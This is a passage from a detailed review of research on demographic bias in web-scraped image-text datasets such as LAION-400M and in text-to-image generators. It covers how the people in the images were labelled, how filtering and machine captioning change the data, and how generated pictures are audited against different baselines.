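Neither audit counted the people in the pictures. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues did this by hand in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) for part of Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images with cleaned-up alt text. Three paid annotators looked at each of 35,347 people in 18,889 images. They judged age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity from a crop of the person, so that the rest of the scene would not influence them. The researchers took the majority answer and published the labels as PHASE.

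In this sample, 63.6% of the people looked like men and 35.1% like women. White-looking people made up 62.5%, and no other ethnic group exceeded 10%. The sample had 13,651 White-looking men and 823 Black-looking women. Annotators described 43% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5% of the women and 27% of the men as doing sport.

Garcia and colleagues' further conclusion, that Google's web-scraped dataset is more unbalanced than the hand-captioned MS-COCO, depends on whether imbalance is measured as a difference or a ratio. The gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points in Google's dataset and 23.7 in MS-COCO, but far more people in MS-COCO have no clear gender label, which lowers both shares and therefore the gap between them. As a ratio, MS-COCO has 2.0 men for every woman and Google's dataset has 1.8. The ratio of lighter to darker skin is also higher in MS-COCO, at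 7.5 against 5.1.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026) extended this kind of count from a sample to a whole dataset. Some of the links had stopped working, so the count covered 375.7 million pairs, or 90.7% of the original.

An object detector drew a box around each person it found. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software couldn't reliably match human judgements of gender in smaller ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked 200 images and found that the detector had labelled 82.5% of them correctly. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the detector had missed someone.

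The researchers used three AI models that can read images to sort 3 million boxes by gender into male, female, mixed and unclear. They chose 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all with unanimous labels, to train and test a smaller classifier, which then labelled the full dataset.

For race and ethnicity, the researchers also searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms that suggested each of seven categories. They kept a person as a training example only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

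The finished classifiers matched the expected label on 97% of test examples for gender and 87% for race and ethnicity. Those examples came from the same pool of mostly unanimous cases, which leaves out many of the ambiguous pictures on the web. The gender classifier scored 95% on PHASE and 90% on FACET, two datasets with human labels.

### Who appears

About 42% of the boxes in LAION-400M show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among the boxes with a definite gender, about 55% show men, compared with 64% in PHASE.

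The classifier labeled about 28% of all boxes as White-looking people, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black-looking people. It marked more than half of the boxes as unclear, so White-looking people make up most of those with a group label. Their true share may be higher than 28%, because in tests the classifier marked White-looking people as unclear more often than people in other groups. But across the whole dataset, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may also be missing Black-looking people.

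The captions also name countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia less often than their populations would suggest. China is the most frequently named country, with 1.78 million images, but only 24% of those show a person. For the United States, 36% of images show a person, which makes it the most frequently named country among images with people.

Girrbach and colleagues ran the same software on CC12M, another web-scraped dataset, and found a similar mix of people, with a somewhat larger White share. Aubin and colleagues had an AI model label about 5 million images from MONET, and European and North American contexts dominated those too. The MONET result adds little independent evidence, since almost half of MONET's images come from LAION.

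An audit's results can depend as much on the choice of classifier as on the choice of dataset. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examines a sample of one million links from LAION-5B with two common face classifiers. FairFace labelled 57–61% of the people as male, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% as male. Both results show a male majority, as the other audits do, but the difference between them is larger than the differences many audits report as findings.

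### One caption for the whole picture

Girrbach and colleagues found both men and women in only 17% of the LAION-400M images with people. They argue that this gives models ample opportunity to link words with gender, because a caption describes a whole image rather than a particular person in it.

Suppose a caption reads "Nurse receives award from mayor", and the photograph shows a woman in scrubs and a man in a suit. The pair doesn't indicate which of them is the nurse. If every picture showed a man and a woman together, "nurse" would appear equally often with men and women, so co-occurrence alone would not link the word to either.

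When a picture shows only women, the training data pairs every word of its caption with women, including words for the place, the prize and the weather. Most pictures of people show only one perceived gender, so mixed pictures do little to reduce any imbalance in who appears beside a word.

### Crime words

Girrbach and colleagues next looked for harmful associations. They listed 63 words connected with crime, such as "thief", "fraud", "terrorist", "arrest" and "suspect", and collected the images whose captions contained any of them. After setting aside images with unclear or mixed labels, they compared each group's share of this collection with its share of the whole dataset:

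relative change = (share beside crime words − share overall) / share overall

For people who look Middle Eastern, the relative change in images with crime words was +206%. For example, with invented shares, a group that made up 3% of the labelled images overall and 9.18% of those with crime words would have a relative change of (9.18 − 3)/3 = 2.06, or +206%.

| Perceived group | Relative change beside crime words |
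|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A large relative change doesn't mean that a group appears most often. If White-looking people made up 60% of the labelled images overall, a relative drop of 22% would leave them at 46.8% of the images with crime words, about five times as many as the group whose share had tripled to 9.18%.

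A photograph captioned with the word "arrest" could show a police officer, a victim or a judge rather than the person accused. Some words on the list also have harmless meanings, such as "battery", which in a shop's caption would usually mean the kind that powers a phone. The test measures how often each group appears alongside crime-related words, so it doesn't show that captions portray the group as criminal. However, a model trained on the pairs learns from these co-occurrences regardless of the pictured person's role.

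### Rare groups and skewed pairings

A generator may rarely show a group for some word because the group is rare in the training pictures as a whole, or because it is common overall but seldom appears beside that word. Relative change helps to tell these causes apart, since it is near zero in the first case and strongly negative in the second. Women make up 35% of the boxes in LAION-400M, so if they appeared in only 5% of the pictures captioned "plumber", overall rarity could not explain that low share.

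The two causes also affect the parts of a generator differently. An ideal CLIP model learns the logarithm of the ratio behind relative change (a ratio of 3.06 for a group at +206%), no matter how rare the group is. The denoising network learns what share of the pictures for a caption show the group.

So adding pictures of a rare group can make a bad association more visible. If a developer included each of the invented group's pairs five times instead of once, the group's share of all images would rise from 3% to about 13%, and its share of images with crime words would rise from 9.18% to about 34%. An ideal generator trained on the new data would draw the group in about a third of its pictures for captions with those words. To avoid this, the extra pictures would need different captions from the old ones.

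In LAION-400M, people who look Middle Eastern appear in only a small fraction of the images, and a disproportionate number of those images have crime words in the caption. People who look white are common throughout the dataset, so they appear beside a wide range of unrelated words.

### Sentiment and topics

The captions also differ in tone. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a program that rates text by its positive and negative words, and left out captions with a neutral score. Among the rest, 33% of captions for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. Among ethnic groups, captions for people who look Middle Eastern were most often negative, at 40%. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained sentiment model, so it doesn't depend on VADER's word list.

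LAION's captions for women are more positive on average than those for men, but also more often degrading, which fits the results of the 2021 search. When Girrbach and colleagues applied the hate-speech detector from the 2023 audit, it flagged captions for pictures of women as hateful more often than those for men at every cut-off they used. The detector measured hatred of women in particular, and much of the text it flagged was sexual.

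Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so the researchers had an AI model write a description of every person, including clothes, activity and surroundings. They then matched these 200 million descriptions with 2,392 topics using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break an embedding down into a few recurring features. They again used pointwise mutual information to measure how closely each topic was associated with each group.

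Sports were more typical of men, while "culture" and traditional music were more typical of women. Basketball ranked first for Black-looking men, whose top 20 topics also included assault. The top topics for Middle Eastern-looking men included Islam, weapons and the military. The top topics for White-looking women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers. Girrbach and colleagues interpret such generic topics as a sign that White people are the default in the dataset.

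Individual topics are less reliable than the broad themes. The highest-ranked topics for Black-looking women were "curriculum" and "curling", the latter perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair. "Java (programming language)" ranked highly for people who look Southeast Asian because Java is also an Indonesian island.

This analysis uses another AI model's descriptions of the pictures, not the captions that CLIP or Stable Diffusion learned from. It is still relevant to a generator, because a generator has to learn the whole picture. If men who look Middle Eastern often appear with weapons in the training pictures, a generator could add weapons to a portrait of such a man even if no caption mentioned them.

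### Labelling people by appearance

Researchers use kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, to check labels based on appearance. Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

For PHASE, agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.89 for gender, 0.41 for ethnicity and 0.24 for skin tone on a six-level scale. When Garcia and colleagues merged the six levels into lighter and darker, agreement on skin tone rose to 0.59. Nearly three quarters of the annotators who gave a nationality were from the United States, so even this level of agreement may partly reflect a shared background.

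Two people labelled 648 images to validate the LAION-400M labels. For race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with them at an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.638, and they agreed with each other at 0.654. If the eight possible answers (seven groups and "unclear") were equally common, both figures would correspond to matching labels on about 70% of the images. Agreement was higher than in PHASE partly because the researchers chose images that covered the classifier's own categories evenly.

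The classifier therefore agrees with a person about as well as two people agree with each other. This is reassuring about the software, but it also shows how uncertain the categories are. The annotators often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are inconsistent, since some refer to skin colour and others to regions. They also had to assign countries to groups, and moved Iran, for example, from South Asian to Middle Eastern.

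Gender was much easier to classify. The classifier and the annotators never confused men with women, although they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was clear enough to judge. In some of these cases, the classifier relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. The classifier and the annotators had only two gender labels, so the audit can't show how non-binary people appear in the data.

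Random labelling errors tend to make groups look more alike and would hide real differences, but errors that depend on clothes or setting can create false differences. If a classifier labels a half-hidden soldier as male because of the uniform, it adds to the count of men beside the word "soldier". Similar errors could affect ethnicity. The training examples for "Middle Eastern" all came from pictures whose captions named a country in the region or used a related term, and many of these may be news photographs of conflict. A classifier trained on them might learn to treat military clothing as a sign of Middle Eastern appearance, which would inflate the +206%. Nobody has measured this effect. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain all of such a large result, but its exact size is less reliable than the figures for men and women.

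### From the data to a model's behaviour

Most audits count how often a word appears with one attribute. A model also carries over associations from related words, and it may learn common patterns better than rare ones. Girrbach and colleagues therefore compared their counts with the behaviour of trained models. A later section covers this comparison.

*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2023 audit, also tested CLIP-type models trained on the two LAION datasets. The test used the Chicago Face Database, which contains standardised portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts, who had chosen their own race and gender labels. For each portrait, a model had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal" and "gorilla". With the larger dataset, the tendency to choose "human being" fell by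 half, and the tendency to label Black men as criminals rose fivefold. The researchers concluded that scaling up the data had made the bias worse.

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with a larger set of 14 models and got a different result. The larger dataset made models better at choosing "human being" for every group. With the larger dataset, the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the large models, but fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones.

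The models differed in more than dataset size. Judging by the names of the released files, the large model trained on LAION-2B-en processed 32 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the large model trained on LAION-400M. The only neutral option the models had was "human being", and none of them generates pictures. Even so, large and small models were trained on the same two datasets and changed in opposite directions, which nobody could have predicted by counting the captions or the people in them.

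## How web sources, filters and caption writing skew the pairs

The audits in the previous section counted people in finished datasets. By then, people had chosen which photographs to put online and written text to go with them, and developers had used software to decide which pairs to keep. Increasingly, developers also use software to replace the text.

### Pictures on the web

For *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues searched Google Images for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and downloaded the top 100 results for each. Three paid coders judged the gender of each face. The researchers scored every category from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), so a score of 0.14 means 57% of the faces looked male.

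Of the occupations, 685 could be matched with US employment statistics. The average score was 0.15 for the images and 0.08 for the workforce, or about 57.5% men compared with 54%. This gap of 3.5 percentage points is fairly small, but an average across occupations can hide larger errors in opposite directions, such as too many women among the nurses and too many men among the engineers.

Guilbeault and colleagues also measured how closely news text associated each category with words for men or women. Both female-typed and male-typed categories were more strongly gendered in the images than in the text. The average score over 2,986 categories was 0.14 for images and 0.03 for text. The text score isn't a share of people, so this difference is harder to interpret than the comparison with employment figures. According to the researchers, the bias is stronger in images because text can leave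 out gender, while a photograph of a person rarely does.

Google's ranking could have caused part of the skew, but probably not all of it, since the researchers found similar results in images from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb. In a follow-up study of 1.4 million online images and videos, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women were also portrayed as younger than men, especially in high-status occupations.

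Web collections also draw heavily on English-language and Western sites. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl used to compare filtering methods. In a sample of 100,000 captions, 35.5% were in English, far more than in any other language. Servers in the United States hosted most of the websites, although this count may partly reflect where the researchers connected from.

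### Filtering by image-text similarity

CommonPool's developers offer a CLIP similarity filter much like LAION's. Hong and colleagues applied it to 12.8 million pairs, kept the 30% with the highest scores and compared the set before and after filtering.

The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, which would raise the share of English from about 36% to 57%. CLIP learned from English text, so it can give a low score to an accurate caption in another language. Captions in Spanish, Dutch and French did better than those in most non-Western languages. Among English captions alone, the advantage of Western sources was smaller and sometimes disappeared.

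To measure the filter's effect on images of people, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and kept the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Male-looking faces outnumbered female-looking ones by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so the share of women fell from about 41% to 38%. Among people who looked younger than 20, girls and women passed the filter more often than boys and men, while above that age men passed more often.

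Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that are already scarce. Their results for race fit this pattern only partly. White-looking people made up 66.8% of the faces before filtering, but Black-looking and Latino-looking people passed the filter at higher rates. Asian-looking people passed least often. The researchers assigned these groups using CLIP embeddings, so any errors CLIP makes about race affect both the filter and the measurement.

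The link between words and visual features depends most on which combinations pass the filter. Captions that contained "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they also had a word for men, while those with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they also had a word for women. The contrastive loss gives a reason to expect this. If perceived gender helps CLIP to recognise a nurse, a photograph of a male nurse will score lower than a similar one of a female nurse and is more likely to miss the cut-off. Suppose the filter kept 30% of the 900 women in the invented nurse collection and 20% of the 100 men. That would leave 270 women and 20 men, raising the share of women from 90% to 93%.

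The pass rates alone don't prove that CLIP caused these differences. Hong and colleagues point out that pictures of one group may come from websites with better captions. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of site, 20 percentage points above the next, perhaps because sellers describe their pictures carefully for buyers. The researchers didn't train generators on the filtered and unfiltered pairs, so they didn't directly test how much of the change reaches generated pictures.

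### Filtering by attractiveness

Some developers also keep only images that a model scores as attractive. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses an image's CLIP embedding to predict how people would rate the image from 1 to 10. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained it on three sets of ratings. The largest covered 255,530 photographs from an English-language photography contest site. The others covered 146,372 generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts and 26,730 images rated by 18. He chose the network's design and the mix of ratings based on which results looked best to him.

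About 1.2 billion LAION images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and about 625,000 scored at least 6.5. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions above and below 6.5. Of the identity words they searched for, "woman" and "women" were the most strongly associated with high scores. Captions that mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less common in the high-scoring group than expected by chance. In that group, 15,706 captions mentioned women, 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary".

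The predictor therefore favours pictures whose captions mention women, while the CLIP filter removed a larger share of female-looking faces than of male-looking ones. Their combined effect is hard to judge. Taylor and colleagues' comparison also starts with images that had already scored 4.5, so it doesn't show whom that first cut removed.

The scores also affect settings and styles. When Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, only 177 reached 6.5. Most of those were paintings, prints or photographs by Western or Japanese artists, and none came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The researchers describe this as an imperial gaze, but they also note that the predictor gives low scores to three-dimensional objects in general. Only one of the 37,709 images of European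 sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so the type of object explains some of the gap between cultures.

### Removing sexual and violent images

The evidence about filters for sexual and violent content is better, because OpenAI trained generators with and without them. In its 2022 post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company explains that it set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images and accepted many false alarms as a result. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break the company's content rules.

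OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers used to filter it might also be biased.

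Word counts supported this explanation. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, the share of "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48%. A change that small can't explain the results for "a ceo" if the generator reproduced the proportions in its data. The filters may have removed a much larger share of female executives than of women in general, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change. OpenAI published no counts for executives, so the cause remains unclear.

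### Reweighting the remaining images

OpenAI then tried to correct the proportions the filters had changed, without restoring the removed images. In its example, the data starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog. Doubling the training loss for each dog picture has the same effect as including it twice, so cats and dogs are balanced again.

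A real dataset has too many overlapping categories to do this by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets, and had it estimate which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image x is

w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the example with pets, dogs make up half the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data. An ideal classifier would give a dog picture a 60% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, so its weight would be 1.5. A cat picture would get a 43% chance and a weight of 0.75. Each dog would then count twice as much as each cat, which would restore the even split in the unfiltered data.

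The classifier has to be fairly crude for this to work. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give all the remaining images the same weight. OpenAI used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories without reproducing the filter's decisions.

When OpenAI continued training the filtered model with these weights, its pictures for the prompts that had revealed the problem became much more like the unfiltered model's. In the weighted captions, "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequencies. But reweighting was meant only to restore the original proportions, and the unfiltered model already drew more male than female executives. Reweighting also can't recover the removed pictures. It only gives more weight to the pictures of women that the classifiers let through.

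For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones for content such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. The looser filters may have contributed, but OpenAI had also changed how it captioned the training images.

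### What people leave out of captions

Filters influence which pictures stay in a dataset, and the words paired with those pictures depend partly on why someone wrote the captions. A stock photo seller writing alt text has a reason to name any attribute a buyer might search for, but people just describing a scene often mention an attribute only when it seems unusual.

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, found racial bias in MS-COCO's hand-written captions. Annotators named the race of people who looked white 0.03% of the time and of people who looked Black 0.54% of the time, or 18 times as often. Of the captions that described someone as white, 26.9% also mentioned a person of another race. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the annotators treated white as the norm.

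This habit probably has little effect on who appears when a prompt leaves race open. The annotators left race unstated for 9,946 of every 10,000 people who looked Black, so captions without racial terms still cover almost everyone. The habit matters more for prompts that ask for a white person, because very few captions link the word "white" to someone's appearance. Hong and colleagues found that "white" and "black" in CommonPool's captions usually described clothes.

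Gender words are far more common, and here the habit could change the defaults. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) compared pictures and captions for a range of occupations in one million LAION pairs. On average, 68% of the people in the pictures looked male, but men made up only 41% of the people whose gender the web captions stated. If these averages describe a typical occupation, the captions stated gender about three times as often for women as for men.

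This fits a habit of treating men as the default, but captions written to attract people searching for pictures of women would produce the same pattern. The ratio may be lower in LAION as a whole, because Brack and colleagues used only images with aesthetic scores above 6, and captions for high-scoring images mention women unusually often. Uneven naming also distorts measurements of bias amplification, as a later section explains.

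### Captions written by AI models

Many developers now replace some or all of the web text with machine-written captions. Stable Diffusion's developers began doing so with its third version, and Playground v3 was trained only on machine-written captions, according to Brack and colleagues. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) lists DALL·E 3 and Qwen-Image as further examples.

A captioning model writes one word at a time, based on the image, the words so far and the language patterns it learned in training. When the image gives little information, the model can rely on those patterns instead. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) describes a generated caption that said some envelopes were probably for mailing. Nothing in the picture showed this, but text often mentions envelopes and mailing together. Similarly, a model might call a woman in scrubs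 a nurse and a man in scrubs a doctor. A generator trained on those captions would learn from the guesses as if they were facts about the pictures.

Brack and colleagues show several captions for a picture of a distant figure on a cliff in Norway. The web text includes the word "girl", perhaps from the name of a wallpaper site. A small captioning model wrote "man", a larger version wrote "person", and a third model wrote "a lone figure". The same picture could strengthen the link between cliffs and men or leave gender unstated, depending on which captioning model the developer chooses.

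Early tests raised concerns about machine captions. Zhao and colleagues found that one of the newer models they tested added racial or cultural terms to 14 captions, and in 10 of those cases the human captions had none. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) found more gender bias in detailed machine captions than in standard ones. Models trained on the detailed captions amplified gender bias by 30.9% on average, but this result doesn't show what an image generator trained on them would do.

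More recent models do well when a person's gender is easy to see. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) tested six of them on MS-COCO photographs that each show one person. The error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points in every model. Captions without a gendered word counted as correct, so a model could also do well by leaving gender out.

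The same models did much worse when they had to choose a pronoun. Xiang and colleagues showed them pictures of two people and measured whether "his" or "her" was more likely in phrases such as "the doctor and his patient". One model's error rate was 45 percentage points higher for women, while another's was 36 points higher for men. Example captions could also shift the results. In a related test with one person per picture, eight examples showing only women changed the error rate from 27 points higher for women to 27 points higher for men. The effect on ordinary captions was smaller but usually in the same direction, so developers could influence how a captioning model describes gender through the sample captions they give it.

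Pictures in which gender is hard to see are a more demanding test. MS-COCO has 3,410 images in which annotators couldn't tell the person's gender, for example because the person faces away from the camera. *BioPro* (2025) proposes counting how often a model still describes the person with a gendered word.

### Training a generator on different captions

To test the effect on a generator, Brack and colleagues continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion on their million LAION images, keeping the images and their order the same in each run and changing only the captions. They then generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and used FairFace to classify perceived gender. Before the extra training, 52% of the people in the generated pictures looked male, compared with 68% of those in the training images.

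| Training captions | Men in captions | Men in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 41% | 62% |
| Long machine captions | 68% | 70% |
| Machine captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

Both sets of machine captions had almost the same gender balance as the images, and the models trained on them produced a similar balance. Training on machine captions instead of web text brought the generated balance closer to that of the training images (2 percentage points away instead of 6) but moved it further from an even split (20 points instead of 12). In this experiment, accurate captions increased the share of men because the images already showed more men.

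Some results differ greatly from the averages. According to the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, men make up less than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions but around 80% of those in the generated pictures. The researchers suggest that the dataset had too few psychologists to determine the result. They conclude that neither the images nor the captions alone predict a generator's output well, and that its existing components, such as the text encoder, probably also affect it.

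The model trained on long captions also often drew plain grey backgrounds and produced less varied pictures when the prompt gave few details. Its training captions had described nearly everything, so a short prompt was unlike anything it had learned from. Training on captions of random length restored some of the variety, but the average share of men stayed the same.

Differences between captioning models don't always carry over to pictures. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, a text classifier identified which model had written a caption with 99.7% accuracy, but an image classifier couldn't identify the captioning model from pictures generated from those captions. The experiment used the captions as prompts for a generator that was already trained, so it doesn't show what happens when a generator is trained on them.

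Brack and colleagues' experiment mostly shows the effect of accurate captions, since the machine captions closely matched the gender balance of the images. No direct test on generators has isolated the effect of wrong guesses in captions, such as calling a distant figure a man when the picture doesn't show the person's gender.

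## Audits of generated pictures

Most of the psychologists in Brack and colleagues' training pictures looked like women, but their retrained generator mostly drew psychologists who looked like men. A count of the training data alone would not have revealed this, so researchers also audit the generated pictures. These audits require no access to the training data or the network's weights, and for most commercial generators they are the only test that outsiders can run.

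### How an audit works

An auditor writes prompts that name only a job, an activity or "a person", and generates many pictures from each. Classifiers or human raters then label the people in the pictures, making much the same errors as they do with training photographs. The auditor compares the share of people given each label with a baseline.

The number of pictures limits what an audit can detect. If a generator draws women half the time, a sample of 20 pictures has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. With 100 pictures the margin is about 10 points, and with 200 it is about 7. Small samples can reveal an extreme skew for a single job, but not a moderate one.

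Whether a generator overrepresents or underrepresents a group can depend on the baseline. Suppose a generator draws women in 80 of 100 pictures for "a photo of a nurse", and 70% of the nurses in its training pictures look like women. The generator overrepresents women relative to its training pictures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour statistics showing that women made up 87% of registered nurses in 2023, so the generator underrepresents women relative to the US workforce.

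| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Generated share minus baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +30 points | Far too many women |
| Training pictures | 70% | +10 points | Amplified skew towards women |
| US workforce | 87% | −7 points | Slightly too few women |

Auditors also have to choose which labour statistics to compare the pictures with. Gupta and Brown note that women make up about 29% of US janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers. For the prompt "cleaner" they used a weighted average of 46%, which describes neither job. "Scientist" has a similar problem, since women make up about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. Several of the audits below call a gap between the pictures and the workforce "bias amplification", although the comparison involves no training data.

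### The audits of 2023

Three studies from 2023 established this kind of audit for text-to-image generators. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues found stereotypes even in pictures generated from simple, neutral prompts. Stable Diffusion also linked some social groups with poverty and malnourishment, and more careful prompts did not weaken the link. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues examined pictures for 150 occupations. According to Gupta and Brown's summary, Stable Diffusion and the other generators in the study drew mostly white people and men.

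*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared OpenAI's DALL·E 2 with the first version of Stable Diffusion. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. At least 70% of the people in each model's pictures looked white.

Naik and Nushi also compared pictures of 43 occupations with US workforce figures. The share of women was within five percentage points of the official figure for only eight occupations in DALL·E 2's pictures and seven in Stable Diffusion's. DALL·E 2 drew no Black-looking workers for 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none for 37%. Prompts with words such as "intelligent" and "rational" mainly produced pictures of men, while "affectionate" and "sensitive" were most strongly associated with women.

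### Activities, places and objects

These early audits dealt largely with occupations. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), who also labelled LAION-400M, used a wider range of prompts in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Of their 3,217 prompts, 575 named an occupation, 1,405 described everyday activities reported by US workers, 737 named places, and 500 paired a person with a common object.

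Each prompt had five wordings, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Five open generators, two from the Flux family and three from Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, produced 40 pictures for each wording, for a total of 3,217,000. An AI model labelled each figure's gender from a cropped image. The researchers discarded pictures that showed no one, no recognisable gender, or both men and women, which left about 2.3 million.

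The table gives the share of pictures that showed women, averaged over the five generators, for some of the most skewed groups of prompts.

| Prompts | High shares of women | Low shares of women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85% | Football 2%, lawn mowing 3% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Places for cars 7%, industrial sites 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
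| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | Installation jobs 0%, construction 1% |

Occupation prompts gave the most polarised results, and many produced only men. Object prompts were the least polarised, with most producing a mixture that had somewhat more men. Nearly all place prompts, including most of those for offices, produced more men than women. An audit of occupations alone therefore exaggerates how skewed generators are in general.

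The pictures generated from household prompts largely matched traditional gender roles. Women appeared in 68% of the pictures of laundry and 66% of dishwashing, but only 5% of outdoor work on the house. They appeared in 34% of the pictures for ordinary paid work and 24% for making or worrying about money. The prompts that produced mostly women or mostly men were largely the same across the five generators, and the larger generators were not noticeably less biased.

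Girrbach and colleagues compared the pictures for 365 of the occupations with the US workforce. Among jobs with a male majority, the generators produced an even larger share of men in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on the generator. Among jobs with a female majority, they produced an even larger share of women in only 41% to 63% of cases. The researchers count the remaining jobs as cases of reduced bias, but these include any job where a generator turned a female majority into a large male one. The figures are better evidence that generators generally favor men than that they exaggerate whatever majority exists.

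The researchers suspect that generators exaggerate real differences in everyday activities too, but they had no equivalent statistics to test this. Published research supports some of the patterns, such as men mowing lawns more often than women, but supports others much less. The generators drew women in only 9% of pictures of computer gaming, although research that Girrbach and colleagues cite describes the idea that gamers are mostly male as more stereotype than reality.

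### Workers outside the workplace

A prompt that names only an occupation doesn't show whether an association depends on the occupation's usual setting. A generator might draw female nurses because it places them in a hospital ward by default, and draw more men if the prompt moved the nurse to a park. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 92 roles and three kinds of prompt. One named only the role, another added a place and activity that suited it, and the last added an unrelated place and activity. Four generators (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) drew 66,240 pictures, and an AI model labelled 30 attributes in each, from gender and clothing to lighting and camera angle.

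Gender hardly changed in the examples Kolli and colleagues chose. Nurses looked female in 99% of the pictures from every generator, and the share varied by at most five percentage points between the three kinds of prompt. Mechanics looked male in 94% to 100%. Clothing and tools often persisted too. Bakers wore aprons and welders wore gloves at nearly the same rates across prompts. The scenery changed much more. The researchers picked these examples from more than 96,000 labels to illustrate persistence, so they don't represent the typical association.

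Persistent clothing is also easier to justify than persistent gender because clothing, unlike gender, can indicate a person's job. In a picture generated from a prompt for a doctor exercising in a park, a white coat may be the only visible sign that the person is a doctor.

Kolli and colleagues measured how concentrated each attribute was on a few labels by dividing the entropy of the labels by its maximum and subtracting the result from one. The score is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when the same label appears every time. When the researchers calculated the score for each role separately, the average fell from 0.724 with no context to 0.694 in unrelated contexts. The headline result, a rise in the average from 0.452 to 0.499, comes from pooling all the roles, so it may not mean that unrelated contexts strengthen the stereotypes for each role.

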